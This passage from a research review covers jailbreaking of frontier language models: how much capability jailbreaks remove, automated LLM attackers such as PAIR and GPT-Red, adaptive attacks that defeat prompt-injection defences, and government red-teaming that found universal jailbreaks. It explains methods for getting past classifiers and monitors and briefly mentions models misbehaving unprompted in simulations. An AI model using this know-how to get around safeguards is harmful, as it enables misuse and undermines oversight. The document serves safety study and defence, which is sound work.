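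The average also covers a very wide range, from a 1.7% reduction in score for one simple cipher to 75.6% for an attack built from many examples. The automated attack on the classifiers, which lowered scores little on single questions, lowered them much more here. The researchers think its wording interfered with the agent's instructions, which an attacker could probably fix. They tested each jailbreak on 30 tasks and describe the whole experiment as preliminary.

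Errors compound over an agent's steps as they do over an attacker's series of questions. The table shows the chance of finishing a task if the steps succeed independently and a single failed step makes the whole task fail.

| Steps | Each step succeeds 98% of the time | Each step succeeds 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 60% |
| 30 | 55% | 21% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.6% |

A jailbreak that lowers the success rate of each step from 98% to 95% would barely change a benchmark score. But it would remove more than a quarter of the model's chance of finishing a ten-step task, and nearly all of its chance of finishing a 100-step task.

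The calculation assumes that nobody notices a mistake. If the agent notices half of its failed steps and retries each of those once, its chance of completing ten steps at 95% per step rises from 60% to 77%. If it notices every failure, one retry per step raises that chance to 98%. Compounding errors are therefore less of an obstacle to attacks on software, where a failed attempt is often obvious and easy to repeat, than to laboratory work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (2026) points out that biological experiments are costly and iterative, and that one step with a low success rate can hold back a whole project.

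The same document contains the closest thing to a check on another developer's model. OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from its automated search on CyberGym, a set of computer security tasks that can take an agent hundreds of actions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it when nothing blocked the attack, a relative loss of 0.7%. The Claude experiment had found an average loss of 40% in agentic work.

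The two results are compatible because one is an average over nine jailbreaks, most of them designed for single questions, and the other is for one attack that OpenAI had picked as the strongest of many. The 1.7% loss from the least damaging cipher on Claude is close to OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's test has the same limitation as the benchmark scores, since the model was evidently willing to do most of the tasks without a jailbreak. But it does show that the loss from a jailbreak needn't grow over hundreds of steps if the loss at each step is close to zero.

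### Whether a safety case can count on the loss

Anthropic's 2025 case for releasing Claude Opus 4 counted a likely loss of ability from jailbreaking as one of several reductions in risk. Zhu and colleagues now advise against relying on any meaningful loss unless a developer has measured it for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

The attacks that reduce a model's abilities least support this advice more directly than the averages do, since both companies have now found some that barely weaken a strong model. The 7.7% average includes many attacks that the classifiers would stop, and a different selection of 28 could have raised or lowered it.

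The evidence for a continuing trend is weaker. All five models come from one company, and the researchers expect other model families to behave the same way but have not tested this. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at ordinary settings lost almost the same amount of ability, so the improvement between neighbouring models can be slight. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three stronger models that Anthropic has released since, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. A reply counted as a success if at least four of five judge models agreed. This was a much larger test of whether attacks work, but it did not measure how much of a model's ability they leave intact.

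The agentic result is the best argument that capability loss still limits attackers to some extent. If attackers could only use heavy ciphers, and had to keep a whole project in cipher to avoid a monitor, they might well lose much of the model's ability. OpenAI still relies on a narrower version of this idea in computer security. It worries less about jailbreaks that fit only one request, because an attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and needing a new jailbreak for each turn would degrade the work and take far more resources. This is plausible, but it gives no protection against a universal jailbreak, which an attacker can reuse at every turn. Government testers found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol that "appeared to preserve" its abilities.

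In OpenAI's CyberGym test with the company's safeguards switched on, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak that kept nearly all of its ability. After OpenAI added further protections, it solved none. Almost all of the reduction came from blocking the attacker rather than from the model doing worse work.

A developer could instead base a safety case on how much it costs to find a working jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks, which broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. That price depends on the attackers' skill, and once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else can use it for free until the developer blocks it.

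## Language models as attackers

A language model can automate much of the search for a jailbreak. PAIR, one of the attacks in the jailbreak tax experiments, is typical. An attacker model receives a harmful goal and writes a prompt, and the target model replies. A judge model then scores how fully the reply meets the goal. The attacker uses the reply and the score to write another prompt, and this repeats until an attempt succeeds or the attack reaches a set limit. The attacker needs only chat access to the target.

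*GPT-Red*, an OpenAI paper (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), found that an attacker that saw the results of its earlier attempts got a model to break its system instructions more often than one that made the same number of attempts independently. The difference was especially clear when the attackers were allowed many attempts.

The set-up can be very simple. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four ordinary reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak nine target models. The attackers tried to get answers to 70 harmful requests, in conversations of ten turns each. For 68 of the 70 (97%), at least one pairing of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score. When the researchers made the requests directly, no target gave such answers to more than 4.3% of them.

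The 97% figure pools 36 pairings, so it is a poor guide to any one model. The four attackers together got top-scoring answers from Claude 4 Sonnet on only 2 requests, but from DeepSeek-V3 on 63. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests against at least one target, while Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 13%, largely because it kept telling the target what it was planning. Sometimes it dropped its role as attacker and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

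### More than 600 pairings

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how success depends on the abilities of both the attacker and the target. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The 29 targets included commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the attackers were all open models. Because safety-trained models often refuse to help with red-teaming, the researchers first fine-tuned the attackers to stop refusing. The fine-tuning changed the attackers' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU general-knowledge test, by at most four percentage points.

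The researchers used PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo, which leads up to the harmful request over several turns. Each attacker had 24 or 25 attempts, depending on the method, at each of 50 requests from HarmBench, and one successful attempt was enough for the request to count as a success. A grader outside the attack loop decided which attempts succeeded. For each pair of attacker and target, the researchers kept the result of the most successful method.

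One study measured capability by MMLU-Pro score. An attacker's average success rate rose roughly in a straight line with its score. Some of this rise reflects basic competence, since a prompt in the wrong format counted as a failed attempt. Success rates fell as the target's score rose, slowly as it approached the best attacker's score of about 62% and quickly once it passed that level.

Attack success correlated more strongly with the attacking model's scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers may rely on persuasion. That is plausible, but stronger models do better in nearly every subject, so the correlations can't establish it.

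With the same attacker, a stronger judge was better at picking the most promising prompt, but it didn't lead the attacker to write better ones. When the researchers graded all 25 attempts, the success rate was nearly the same with every judge.

### Predicting success from the capability gap

The researchers then fitted a curve for each target. It uses odds instead of raw scores, so that an improvement from 89% to 99% counts for much more than one from 20% to 30%. A model that gets 80% of questions right has odds of 4 to 1, or simply 4. If A is the attacker's odds of a correct answer and T is the target's, the median curve is approximately:

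odds of a successful attack = 0.45 × (A / T)^1.73

(The paper gives the same relation as a straight line in log-odds, with a slope of 1.73 and an intercept of −0.79.)

To predict how often human red-teamers will succeed, Panfilov and colleagues assume that a person would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, which is odds of 8.8 to 1. A target that scores 80% has odds of 4 to 1, so A / T is 8.8 / 4, or 2.2. Raising this to the power 1.73 gives 3.9, and multiplying by 0.45 gives odds of success of about 1.8 to 1, or a success rate of 64%.

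| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Target's odds | A / T for the assumed human | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 2.2 | 64% |
| 89.8% | 8.8 | 1.0 | 31% |
| 95% | 19.0 | 0.46 | 11% |

The curve therefore predicts that people will have much less success as models become more capable than they are. It has some support beyond the data used to fit it. A version fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets closely matched the results for the commercial reasoning models. The general pattern also held for PAIR on ClearHarm, another set of harmful requests, although every attacker succeeded more often there.

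The forecast for people is much less certain than the pattern among models. No people took part in the experiment, and the assumed human score is far above that of the best attacker tested. People can also reuse a trick from one request on the next, which these four methods don't do. Near the top of the scale, small differences in the target's score change the forecast a lot, with a predicted success rate of 14% for a target that scores 94% but 7% for one that scores 96%. Expert teams with inside access have also kept finding universal jailbreaks in much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

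It is also unclear how much of the targets' resistance comes from capability, because more capable models may also have had better safety training. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores would predict, and the researchers left them out of the median curve. Llama 2 was known for refusing too much, and Llama 3 8B had apparently been trained against attacks. A developer can evidently make a fairly weak model hard to jailbreak, at least with these attacks.

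All four methods here write prompts in ordinary language, so the curve may not apply to attacks that depend on disguise. A stronger model may be better at recognising a manipulative story and also better at reading a cipher. The result therefore may not contradict Wei and colleagues, who warned in 2023 that larger models would be open to more kinds of disguise.

### Fixed lists and adapted attacks

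If a developer trains a model to refuse 100 known jailbreaks and then tests it on the same 100, a perfect score shows only that those prompts no longer work. An attacker who sees them fail will change them. An adaptive test allows for this by letting the attacker study the defence and revise the attack.

*The Attacker Moves Second* retested 12 published defences in this way. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For example, the success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions planted in the text it reads, rose from 2% to 96%. One of the more resistant defences, a filter called PIGuard, let through 71% of attacks.

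Attacks can also succeed more often when the attacker knows how a defence works. MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions, this suggests that planted instructions are controlling it. An automated search beat MELON 76% of the time when it had no information about this check, and 95% when it had a full description.

Ten of the 12 defences were designed to stop prompt injection, so the study contains less evidence about refusals than its headline figure suggests. But the two jailbreak defences, circuit breakers and RPO, did no better. RPO, which adds a protective prompt, failed 98% of the time. The results show that the defences can be broken, but not whether this can be done with little computing power, because the researchers deliberately gave their attacks a lot of it.

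As a group, people still did better than the automated search. On a subset of the tests, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while contestants in a public competition succeeded every time. But the competition had more than 500 contestants, and a success by any one of them counted, so a typical person might not beat the program. *Claudini* (2026) found that AI research agents can also devise new attack algorithms that outperform existing ones.

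### Will targets outrun attackers?

The fitted curve depends only on the ratio of the two models' odds. The predicted success rate keeps falling if targets improve while the attacker stays the same, but it stays at 31% if attackers and targets improve equally, however capable both become.

A model already in use also becomes easier to attack as better attackers appear. Against a target that scores 80%, the curve predicts that an attacker scoring 62% will succeed 9% of the time, one scoring 80% will succeed 31% of the time, and one scoring 90% will succeed 65% of the time. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retest their existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

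Developers can also use better attackers. OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, against a group of defender models that trained at the same time. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders learned to block one kind of attack, GPT-Red had to find another. In smaller experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI used several defenders with different weaknesses. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

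OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a shorter account of the project, reports that the attacker succeeded in 84% of the scenarios from a prompt injection contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-Red could test its attacks on the target repeatedly before submitting one, which may account for part of the gap. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which come from the user. This test used the same attacker that helped train the model, but GPT-5.6 also withstood a separate set of attacks written by people.

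These gains may not extend to refusals. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks than on its main task, prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol resisted model-level jailbreaks about as well as its recent predecessors. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and its safeguards. These searches produced the jailbreak that barely lowered Sol's CyberGym score.

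The evidence fits a continuing contest between attackers and developers better than a lasting win for either. New models will probably be harder to jailbreak by hand, but attackers can also use new models to help them. A developer has the advantage that it can train a model against its own best attacker before release. So far, the strong results from this kind of training are for prompt injection, and it is not yet known whether refusal training can benefit as much.

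### Compliance or useful answers

None of the studies above checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Panfilov and colleagues relied on the HarmBench grader, which doesn't test whether the instructions would work. TAP and PAIR were the most successful overall of the four methods in that study, and both greatly reduced accuracy when Nikolić and colleagues tried them on maths problems. Many of the successful attacks may therefore have produced poor answers, especially from the weaker targets.

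Hagendorff and colleagues set a higher standard, reserving the top score for answers with detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. But the judges were three language models, whose scores agreed only moderately and could be high for guidance that was convincing but wrong.

Automated attackers can also learn to exploit the grader. In one experiment in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the attacker had to make a model produce a particular phrase and learned to raise its score by repeating the phrase many times in the prompt. The researchers checked their reported successes by hand to exclude such tricks. Grading errors can distort comparisons between target models too. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that a judge mistook one model's carefully structured refusals for compliance, which made that model look easier to jailbreak than it was.

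Some newer work examines the content of the answer more closely. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) reports a StrongREJECT-style score alongside the success rate. When OpenAI trained GPT-Red on jailbreaks, it rewarded the attacker according to how close the target's answer came to a maximally harmful one. It also rejected prompts that already contained the harmful material and only asked for a translation or similar change, because the answer would contain nothing new to the user. These measures exclude some jailbreaks that produce nothing useful, but they don't establish that an answer is correct. OpenAI's CyberGym test came closer to measuring usefulness because the model had to complete the tasks.

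## Government red teams with inside access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two government bodies have attacked OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems with much more information than automated attackers such as PAIR, which see only a model's replies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department, has tested leading models since November 2023. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has helped American developers with security since about 2024, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). Both companies take part voluntarily. AISI does this work to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers secure their systems, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

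In May 2025 AISI began looking for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, and the August release of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle in which AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it and AISI attacked again. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI and AISI attacked successive versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, on models that included Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

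CAISI also found two ordinary security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker, but then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, which worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken over the computer session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Because the victim would have been the user, this was closer to prompt injection than to a jailbreak.

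### What each kind of access adds

When GPT-5.6 doesn't answer a disguised request, an outsider usually can't tell whether the model refused, a filter blocked the exchange, or OpenAI restricted the account. Inside access helps testers tell these cases apart.

The released product is still the best place to confirm a finding, because a jailbreak that gets an answer there has beaten every safeguard in use. Testers learn much less from a failed attempt, since they don't know what stopped it or how close it came to working.

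A tester whose account is exempt from bans can continue after many failures. Suppose a jailbreak takes 300 flagged attempts to develop, and the company bans an account after 20. The exempt tester can find out whether the other safeguards would stop the jailbreak, while an outsider who loses an account after 20 attempts learns only that the bans work.

Classifier labels show whether a filter flagged a request. If no filter flagged it and the reply is still a refusal, the model itself refused. A numerical score also shows how close the request came to passing. If the filter blocks anything above 0.5 and a new wording lowers a request's score from 0.95 to 0.6, an outsider sees two identical blocks, while the tester sees that the new wording came much closer to passing.

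Testers also need the written policy to know what counts as a jailbreak. A model trained with safe completions may explain dangerous biology in general terms, so an outsider who hasn't seen the policy can mistake a permitted answer for a breach. Some monitors write out their reasoning before deciding whether to block an exchange. If a harmful exchange gets through, the tester can read that reasoning to see whether the monitor misinterpreted the exchange or interpreted it correctly and classified it as acceptable. In the first case the monitor needs better training, but in the second the policy may be at fault.

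Switching off single layers lets a tester measure each layer's strength separately. A helpful-only version shows how well the model would answer if it never refused. The table lists who had each kind of access, according to the companies' 2025 accounts and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6.

| Access | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Released product | CAISI, on ChatGPT Agent | Government testers |
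| Account exempt from bans | AISI | Not mentioned |
| Classifier labels or scores | AISI and four private organisations | Government testers |
| Some safeguards switched off | AISI | Government testers |
| Written safeguard policies | AISI | Government testers |
| Monitor's reasoning | AISI and four private organisations | Not mentioned |
| Helpful-only model | AISI | Government testers |

Anthropic mostly doesn't say what each of the two government bodies received. It also gave them the design of its safeguards and a record of vulnerabilities it already knew about, so they didn't have to search without guidance. The four private organisations are red-teaming companies that tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting in June 2026.

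### Separating refusals from filters

Suppose testers send the same 100 disguised harmful requests to two hypothetical systems, and each gives 10 harmful answers. The systems look equally safe to an outsider. The testers then switch off the filters and send the requests again.

| | Cautious model | Compliant model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, all safeguards on | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful answers, filters off | 12 | 80 |
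| Requests the model refused | 88 | 20 |
| Harmful answers the filters stopped | 2 | 70 |

The cautious model's own refusals provide nearly all of its system's protection, while the compliant model depends on its filters. This difference matters when the filters fail or the developer removes them for vetted customers. The cautious model's filters stopped only 2 of its 12 harmful answers, so that system most needs better filters, while the compliant model most needs better refusal training.

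The comparison is valid only if nothing else changes between the two runs. A filter left on by mistake or a system prompt with extra safety instructions would make the model look more cautious than it is.

AISI still uses this method. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), it switched off the model's cyber classifiers to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. That test examined unprompted behaviour, not jailbreaks, but the reasoning is the same. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has also tested GPT-6.2 Astra with classifiers switched off. Such results describe the model rather than the product. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, warns that its scores don't reflect performance in public deployment, where the safeguards are on.

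Switching off the filters leaves the refusals in place, so it doesn't give testers a normal score on dangerous questions. They need a helpful-only model for that. Suppose an ordinary model scores 5 out of 100 on a set of dangerous tasks because it refuses most of them. With a jailbreak it scores 54, and the helpful-only version scores 60. Capability retention is then:

54 / 60 = 90%

Dividing by the ordinary model's 5 would give a meaningless 1,080%. Anthropic gave government testers helpful-only models partly for this purpose and partly so they could score harmful answers more precisely.

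The helpful-only model is an accurate baseline only if refusals don't lower its score. OpenAI describes the versions it gave AISI as having "certain guardrails removed", which may not mean all of them. If the remaining guardrails lowered the helpful-only model's score from 60 to 50, the calculation would give 54 / 50, or 108%, and the jailbreak would seem to have made the model better at the tasks.

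### Universal jailbreaks in every system

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information "with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model" without safeguards.

That sentence is important evidence on the jailbreak tax because AISI attacked several companies' systems with harmful requests, while Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models and mostly used harmless questions. But AISI gives no accuracy scores, so readers can't tell whether "close" means a loss of 2% or 15%. The "similarly capable" model may also be a different model rather than the same one with its safeguards removed.

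A jailbreak has to get past both the model's refusals and any filters to get an answer from a complete system. The refusals in all these systems therefore failed on some input, even where testers focused mostly on the filters.

In 2026, AISI also found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 for computer security requests in every round of testing that OpenAI reports, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks as an agent, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. OpenAI says these jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's abilities, based on public hacking benchmarks, but it doesn't publish the scores.

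OpenAI describes its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. The GPT-5.6 result may therefore overstate how easily testers could break GPT-6 Astra.

### How long a jailbreak takes to find

If testers break every system eventually, counting failures can't distinguish stronger systems from weaker ones. AISI therefore also records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) gives several comparisons and calls the measure "pretty rough".

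| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

The 40-fold difference is real progress, but the two times aren't fully comparable. On the older system, the expert used a public attack, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing it. On the newer system, the expert had to invent an attack, and the seven hours include that work. The 10 minutes were still a fair measure of the danger at the time, because attackers can use public attacks too. If someone published the seven-hour attack, others could use it in minutes until the developer blocked it.

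One search is also a very small sample. If success came at random at a constant average rate, a single seven-hour search would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 280 hours for the true average. A real search isn't that random, since experts learn as they go, but another expert could easily have taken half or twice as long.

Testers' learning also affects comparisons over time. Davies says AISI's attackers improve their methods whenever developers improve their defences. If the testers of the newer system were more skilled, the 40-fold figure understates how much harder the system had become to jailbreak.

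For this comparison, AISI looked for attacks that made a model comply at a high rate. It cautions that compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. When comparing developers and kinds of request, AISI used a stricter standard that required a jailbreak to produce answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

AISI doesn't claim that safeguards make misuse impossible. It expects models with a given level of ability to become cheaper to build, until somebody offers one without good safeguards. Strong safeguards on the best models can delay that point and give governments and others time to prepare. Seven hours of expert work is a small obstacle to a well-funded group, but AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

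### Why some requests are much better protected

The gap between biology and other subjects is nearly as large as the gap between the older and newer systems. Companies have built dedicated classifiers for biological weapons that often have no effect on other requests. Biological misuse may also be easier to define narrowly. A filter can block a category with few innocent uses without annoying many customers, but a security engineer and a criminal may ask the same question about a software flaw.

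Protection can vary even within a subject. AISI found that models sometimes answered harmful requests in a protected category without any jailbreak at all.

OpenAI reports that its monitoring system for GPT-5.6 also caught a larger share of difficult examples about biology (94.8%) than about computer security (80.6%). The two sets may not be equally hard, so the comparison is rough.

These differences help explain why public claims about jailbreaks conflict. Davies describes a model that looks very robust in its system card, but within days people post examples on social media of it producing offensive text. The system card and the posts can both be accurate if the card reports on biological weapons and the posts show a kind of output the company put less effort into preventing.

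Open models are the least protected, and their developers can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. AISI's experts broke them very quickly, about as fast as they broke the less protected commercial systems and got past safeguards on less protected types of request.

### Smarter models are not much harder to break

Some researchers expected jailbreaks to become less of a problem as models grew smart enough to recognise them. AISI tested this idea with data from a contest it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave. AISI compared each model's score on GPQA, a difficult science test, with the average success rate of attacks collected from the contest.

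The relationship between GPQA scores and robustness was weak. A linear fit accounts for about 10% of the variation between models (R² = 0.097). More capable models were slightly more robust on average, but this trend was far smaller than the 40-fold difference between the two systems.

AISI concludes that safeguards depend mainly on how much effort a company puts into them. This is plausible, because the same model can be 30 times harder to break on subjects where its developer has invested in protection. The low R² doesn't establish the cause by itself. It could also be low because the models in the contest had similar abilities, or because GPQA is a poor measure of whatever helps a model recognise an attack.

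Panfilov and colleagues found a clearer effect of capability when language models attacked other language models. AISI's contest provides some of the evidence about human attackers missing from their forecast, and so far that evidence gives little reason to expect capability alone to protect a model.

A model's greater capability can help an attacker. AISI points out that a strong model may understand a language or encoding that the weaker model monitoring it does not. In 2023, Wei and colleagues made a similar argument about filters.

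### Does inside access exaggerate the danger?

OpenAI stresses that real attackers, unlike AISI, can't read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors or study the design of its safeguards, and can lose their accounts. It says AISI therefore found some failures that would have been much harder for a malicious user to find. By the end of the 2025 testing, developing a universal jailbreak against the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which would probably have drawn attention to an ordinary attacker and eventually led to a ban.

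The testers' inside access is a good reason not to use AISI's search times as estimates of how long a criminal would need. It is a weaker reason to discount the jailbreaks themselves, because a tester may need classifier scores to discover a jailbreak, but anyone can then paste the finished prompt into an ordinary account. A jailbreak that works only with the filters switched off poses no direct threat to the public product. Testers can distinguish these cases by trying the finished attack on an ordinary account with every safeguard on.

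The details that testers receive may not stay secret either. Employees change jobs, documents leak, and attackers can learn much about a system by watching which requests it blocks. For similar reasons, cryptographers normally assume that an enemy knows how their system works and lacks only the key. Secrecy can still help a little, as it did for the MELON defence.

Testers also have much less time than the public. Four private organisations had a little over a month with GPT-5.6 before its launch, while attackers can work on a released model for as long as it remains available. Attackers also far outnumber testers, and only one has to succeed and share the result.

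Governments can cut the time further. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a *Politico* report that the White House asked both companies in September 2026 not to give AISI several new models until American officials had tested them. AISI still had some access after that, since it published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in December. But it can't count on early access to every model, and during each week of delay the public may have a model that AISI's experts haven't attacked.

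Account bans are the most convincing part of OpenAI's case. In the invented example of a jailbreak that takes 300 flagged attempts, an attacker who loses an account after every 20 would need 15 accounts. That would stop most casual users. An organised group could buy the accounts, or develop most of the jailbreak on a different system and try it on OpenAI's only at the end. OpenAI doesn't say how many flags AISI set off, so outsiders can't estimate how much the bans would hinder such a group.

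### Reporting, fixing and retesting

During the 2025 work, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test versions in response to what AISI found. Some reports exposed configuration mistakes in OpenAI's products that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Others led OpenAI to fix its policy enforcement or train its classifiers further. AISI thought the complete system had become substantially stronger by the end.

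Anthropic similarly reports that government testers misled its early classifiers with false statements placed in the text, and got past others by disguising text in various ways. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It targets classifiers, not refusals.

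Nearly all the 2025 repairs that the two companies describe were to filters, account enforcement or product settings, and none that they list was a change to the main model's refusal training. A developer can update a filter without retraining the main model, so this may have been the fastest way to respond. As a result, the published record of government testing contains more evidence about system-level safeguards than about refusals. OpenAI says that it concentrated on system-level protections for GPT-5.6, then did more work on the model's own resistance for GPT-6 Astra.

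A fix can cover one attack or a whole class of them. After testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of just blocking that disguise. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported in GPT-5.6, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. If an old jailbreak no longer works, testers know it was fixed, but they need to look for new variants to find out whether the underlying weakness is gone.

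Software companies have long asked researchers to report flaws privately and wait for a fix before publishing. AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have examined how far this practice can apply to AI safeguards. The fit is imperfect because a software patch can often remove a flaw completely, while a slightly different prompt may make a blocked jailbreak work again. Private reporting also does little for open models that people have already downloaded. It is still clearly useful for commercial models, and severity ratings can help a developer decide which reports to handle first.

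Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. A delay protects users while the attack still works, but a company could also use it to postpone embarrassing findings. The length of the delay and the handling of disputes are therefore important.

### What stays unpublished

Both companies have good reasons not to publish the jailbreak prompts, and AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous test tasks. But much of what they leave out would be safe to release and would help readers interpret the results.

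AISI doesn't name the two systems behind the 40-fold difference, so readers can't tell whether one company improved or two companies differed. It says its report is meant to show broad trends, and naming companies might make them less willing to cooperate. The government testers had the access needed to measure how often their jailbreaks worked on the model alone, compared with the complete system, and how much accuracy a jailbroken model lost compared with the helpful-only version. Neither company's 2025 account gives either figure.

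The arrangement also makes the evidence look less independent. Most of what is public about AISI's jailbreak testing of GPT-5.6 comes from a few sentences in OpenAI's own system card. To its credit, OpenAI included the unwelcome finding that every round produced universal jailbreaks, but readers still have to trust the company's choice of what to include.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four organisations. The programme has rules for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and delaying publication.

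Much of this work examines whether models pursue aims their developers didn't intend, rather than whether users can jailbreak them. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from the organisation will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI says the programme as a whole also covers safeguards and monitoring systems, so it may produce evidence relevant to jailbreaks.

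The access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

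Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A similar right would let jailbreak testers say which safeguards were on, what they knew about the system and how long they had to test it, without revealing their prompts.

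## GPT-6.2 Astra tested with its classifiers switched off

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, already reports which configurations of a model it had for each test, whether it took the developer's money, and whether it thinks its access was inadequate. In autumn 2026 OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, some with safeguards switched off. An early version without its biological classifiers refused almost none of the requests in one dangerous category, while the versions with every safeguard on refused all of them.

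SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model, and published a summary on 2 December. OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

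### One checkpoint, several sets of safeguards

The versions shared a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) but had different safeguards. In one, OpenAI had switched off the biological classifiers, but the model could still refuse. Another had neither classifiers nor biological refusals. SecureBio calls this version "railfree", which its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives as another name for a helpful-only model. OpenAI also supplied three configurations with full production safeguards.

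Advanced Screening Evasion, the benchmark that exposed the problem, tests whether an AI agent can get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request in it, even with their classifiers off.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Model's own biological refusals | Biological classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, classifiers off | Left in place | Off | 2.1% |
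| Updated version, classifiers off | Left in place | Off | 100% |
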